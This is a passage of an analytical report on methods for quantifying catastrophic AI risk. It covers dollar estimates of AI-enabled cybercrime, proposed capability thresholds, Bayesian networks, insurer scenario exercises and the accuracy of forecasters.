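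The 60 percent success rate shows how much can depend on the method. It comes from the 6 out of 10 runs in which Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps in an attack, mostly taken from Barrett's human panel:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084.

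This is about a seventh of the simulation's figure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it. Using 8.4 percent in the two categories that rely on the simulation would lower the total only to about $52 billion, because 73 percent of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes.

That is a bigger problem if the purpose is to estimate the risk of catastrophe, because the model could be badly wrong about catastrophes and still give almost the same total. The two categories closest to OpenAI's imagined disasters are disruption of critical infrastructure and a strategic attack on a whole country. Together they add less than $10 million to the $67.9 billion total, because Anterola and colleagues assumed that the extra attempts would succeed only 1 time in 500 and 1 time in 1,000. If those guesses were 100 times too low, the total would rise by less than $1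 billion, or about 1 percent.

The total counts extra attacks but not the help that AI gives to attackers who were already active. If the existing 50,000 ransomware attacks on large companies succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, that alone would add $20 billion. The total also leaves out defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if AI let defenders prevent half of the common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

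Their strongest conclusion is that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year, which holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. They take the $1 billion figure from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, so thousands of small frauds could together exceed their benchmark without any of them meeting the law's definition of a catastrophe.

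#### The proposed minimum thresholds

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on these dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens had a success rate on The Last Ones that was distinguishable from zero. Outsiders could test this, which makes it much clearer than a phrase like "reasonably hardened targets".

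However, one lucky run is enough to satisfy the statistical rule, which is meant to prevent this. The rule applies when the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero, and that happens whenever a model succeeds at least once. With one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25 percent. A rule that required a rate above, say, 5 percent would work better.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found that they could not set a numerical threshold. No available test combined coverage of the whole path to an attack, room for scores to rise, and validation by several organisations. They also had no record of similar attacks to test a model against. It is also uncertain how to combine the probabilities of the steps in an attack. If an attacker must complete every step, the probabilities multiply, and one hard step keeps the overall chance of success low. But some steps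 may have alternatives. With three independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Experts who disagree about the number of routes could therefore reach very different estimates even if they agree about each route.

The threshold for AI research requires no estimate of harm. A model would cross it if a company's progress ran at five times its earlier rate for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues derived this by treating two companies' thresholds as equivalent. Doubling the rate for a year produces one extra year's worth of progress, and so does a fivefold rate for three months, because (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1.

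They applied the rule to Mythos Preview using an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year for an earlier pair of models. The newer rate was 2.7 times the earlier one, so the model was below the threshold. Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation, but it does not show whether AI caused the acceleration. Nobody has measured how much the risk of catastrophe rises when progress speeds up.

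### Updating the estimates

A fixed threshold treats a model just below it as safe and one just above it as dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives.

In an invented example, analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model can carry out long attacks without help. They expect an attack to succeed 40 percent of the time if it can and 5 percent if it cannot, so the overall probability is

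0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5 percent.

The model then passes a test that capable models pass 90 percent of the time and incapable models pass 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable rises to 66 percent, and the probability of a successful attack rises to 28 percent. A larger network might include the attacker's skill, the victim's defences and the developer's safeguards.

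Jackson and colleagues also criticise existing thresholds for using words such as "meaningful" without defining them, and for comparing each model with earlier AI models instead of with a world without AI. Comparing only with earlier models could make each small increase in risk look acceptable while the total risk kept growing.

Analysts have used Bayesian networks for rare events such as ship collisions and chains of industrial accidents. A network can produce an estimate without a past catastrophe, but Jackson and colleagues accept that no objective data exist for validating a network against an intolerable AI risk. They suggest checking whether its structure matches known attacks and whether it predicts new incidents from earlier data alone. Predicting ordinary break-ins well would justify more trust in the network's estimates for break-ins, but its estimate for a catastrophe would still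 depend on links that ordinary incidents do not test.

### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

All these methods start from a list of possible disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses disasters missing from the list. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. It proposes that teams of writers keep producing detailed scenarios, and that separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be.

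Their model is an exercise in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, to understand the risk of terrorism. One was a car bomb that spreads radioactive material through Atlanta, for which the Treasury specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction. These details let an insurer look up which of its insured buildings would be affected, which it couldn't do if asked only about "a terrorist attack".

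Carpenter and colleagues calculate a scenario's expected loss by multiplying its yearly frequency by its average cost. For example, a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If analysts who do not write scenarios have only a 20 percent chance of thinking of this disaster, their estimates will leave out an average of $80 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that such analysts underestimate how often catastrophes will happen.

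The conclusion depends on the assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. The paper acknowledges that estimated losses from an imagined disaster can't be checked against real ones. If underwriters consistently overestimate the risk from vivid scenarios, adding more scenarios could make the total less accurate. Two scenarios might also describe overlapping events, so adding their losses would count some damage twice. The process is more clearly useful for revealing a missing safeguard, because a company can fix a weakness without knowing the probability of the scenario that exposed it.

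Insurers have so far been cautious about AI. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Some insurers sell cover for limited failures, such as losses caused by a faulty chatbot. An insurer may exclude AI because it lacks data or fears that one faulty model would cause thousands of claims at once, so an exclusion does not mean that it expects a catastrophe. Insurance prices are also a poor guide to the worst cases, because an insurer pays nothing beyond a policy's limit.

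### Do good forecasters know the risk of catastrophe?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, to estimate various risks up to 2100. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, but most of the disagreement remained.

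Some of the shorter-term questions had been resolved by 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. One did in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that people's accuracy had little connection with their views on long-term risk. The results therefore give no good reason to prefer either the 12 percent or the 2 percent estimate.

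Both groups underestimated AI progress, which weakens any low estimate of the chance of catastrophe that depended on slow progress. But someone could predict test scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether attackers will use a model or whether defenders will stop them.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see no sound basis for such probabilities, have also argued that the usual ways of scoring forecasters barely penalise large errors about rare events. One such method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If an event's true chance is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, the error adds only about 0.0001 to their score on average. Saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent adds 0.01, about 100 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare disasters a hundredfold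 and still have an excellent overall score.

The same arithmetic would hide many underestimates, so the objection applies to a developer who calls the risk "low" as well as to a critic who puts it at 12 percent. The objection is strongest against policies that depend on a single estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A risk model can still help a developer choose between safeguards if one of them reduces the risk under every plausible set of estimates. If the choice depends on which expert's estimate is used for one step, the developer knows which step to study next.
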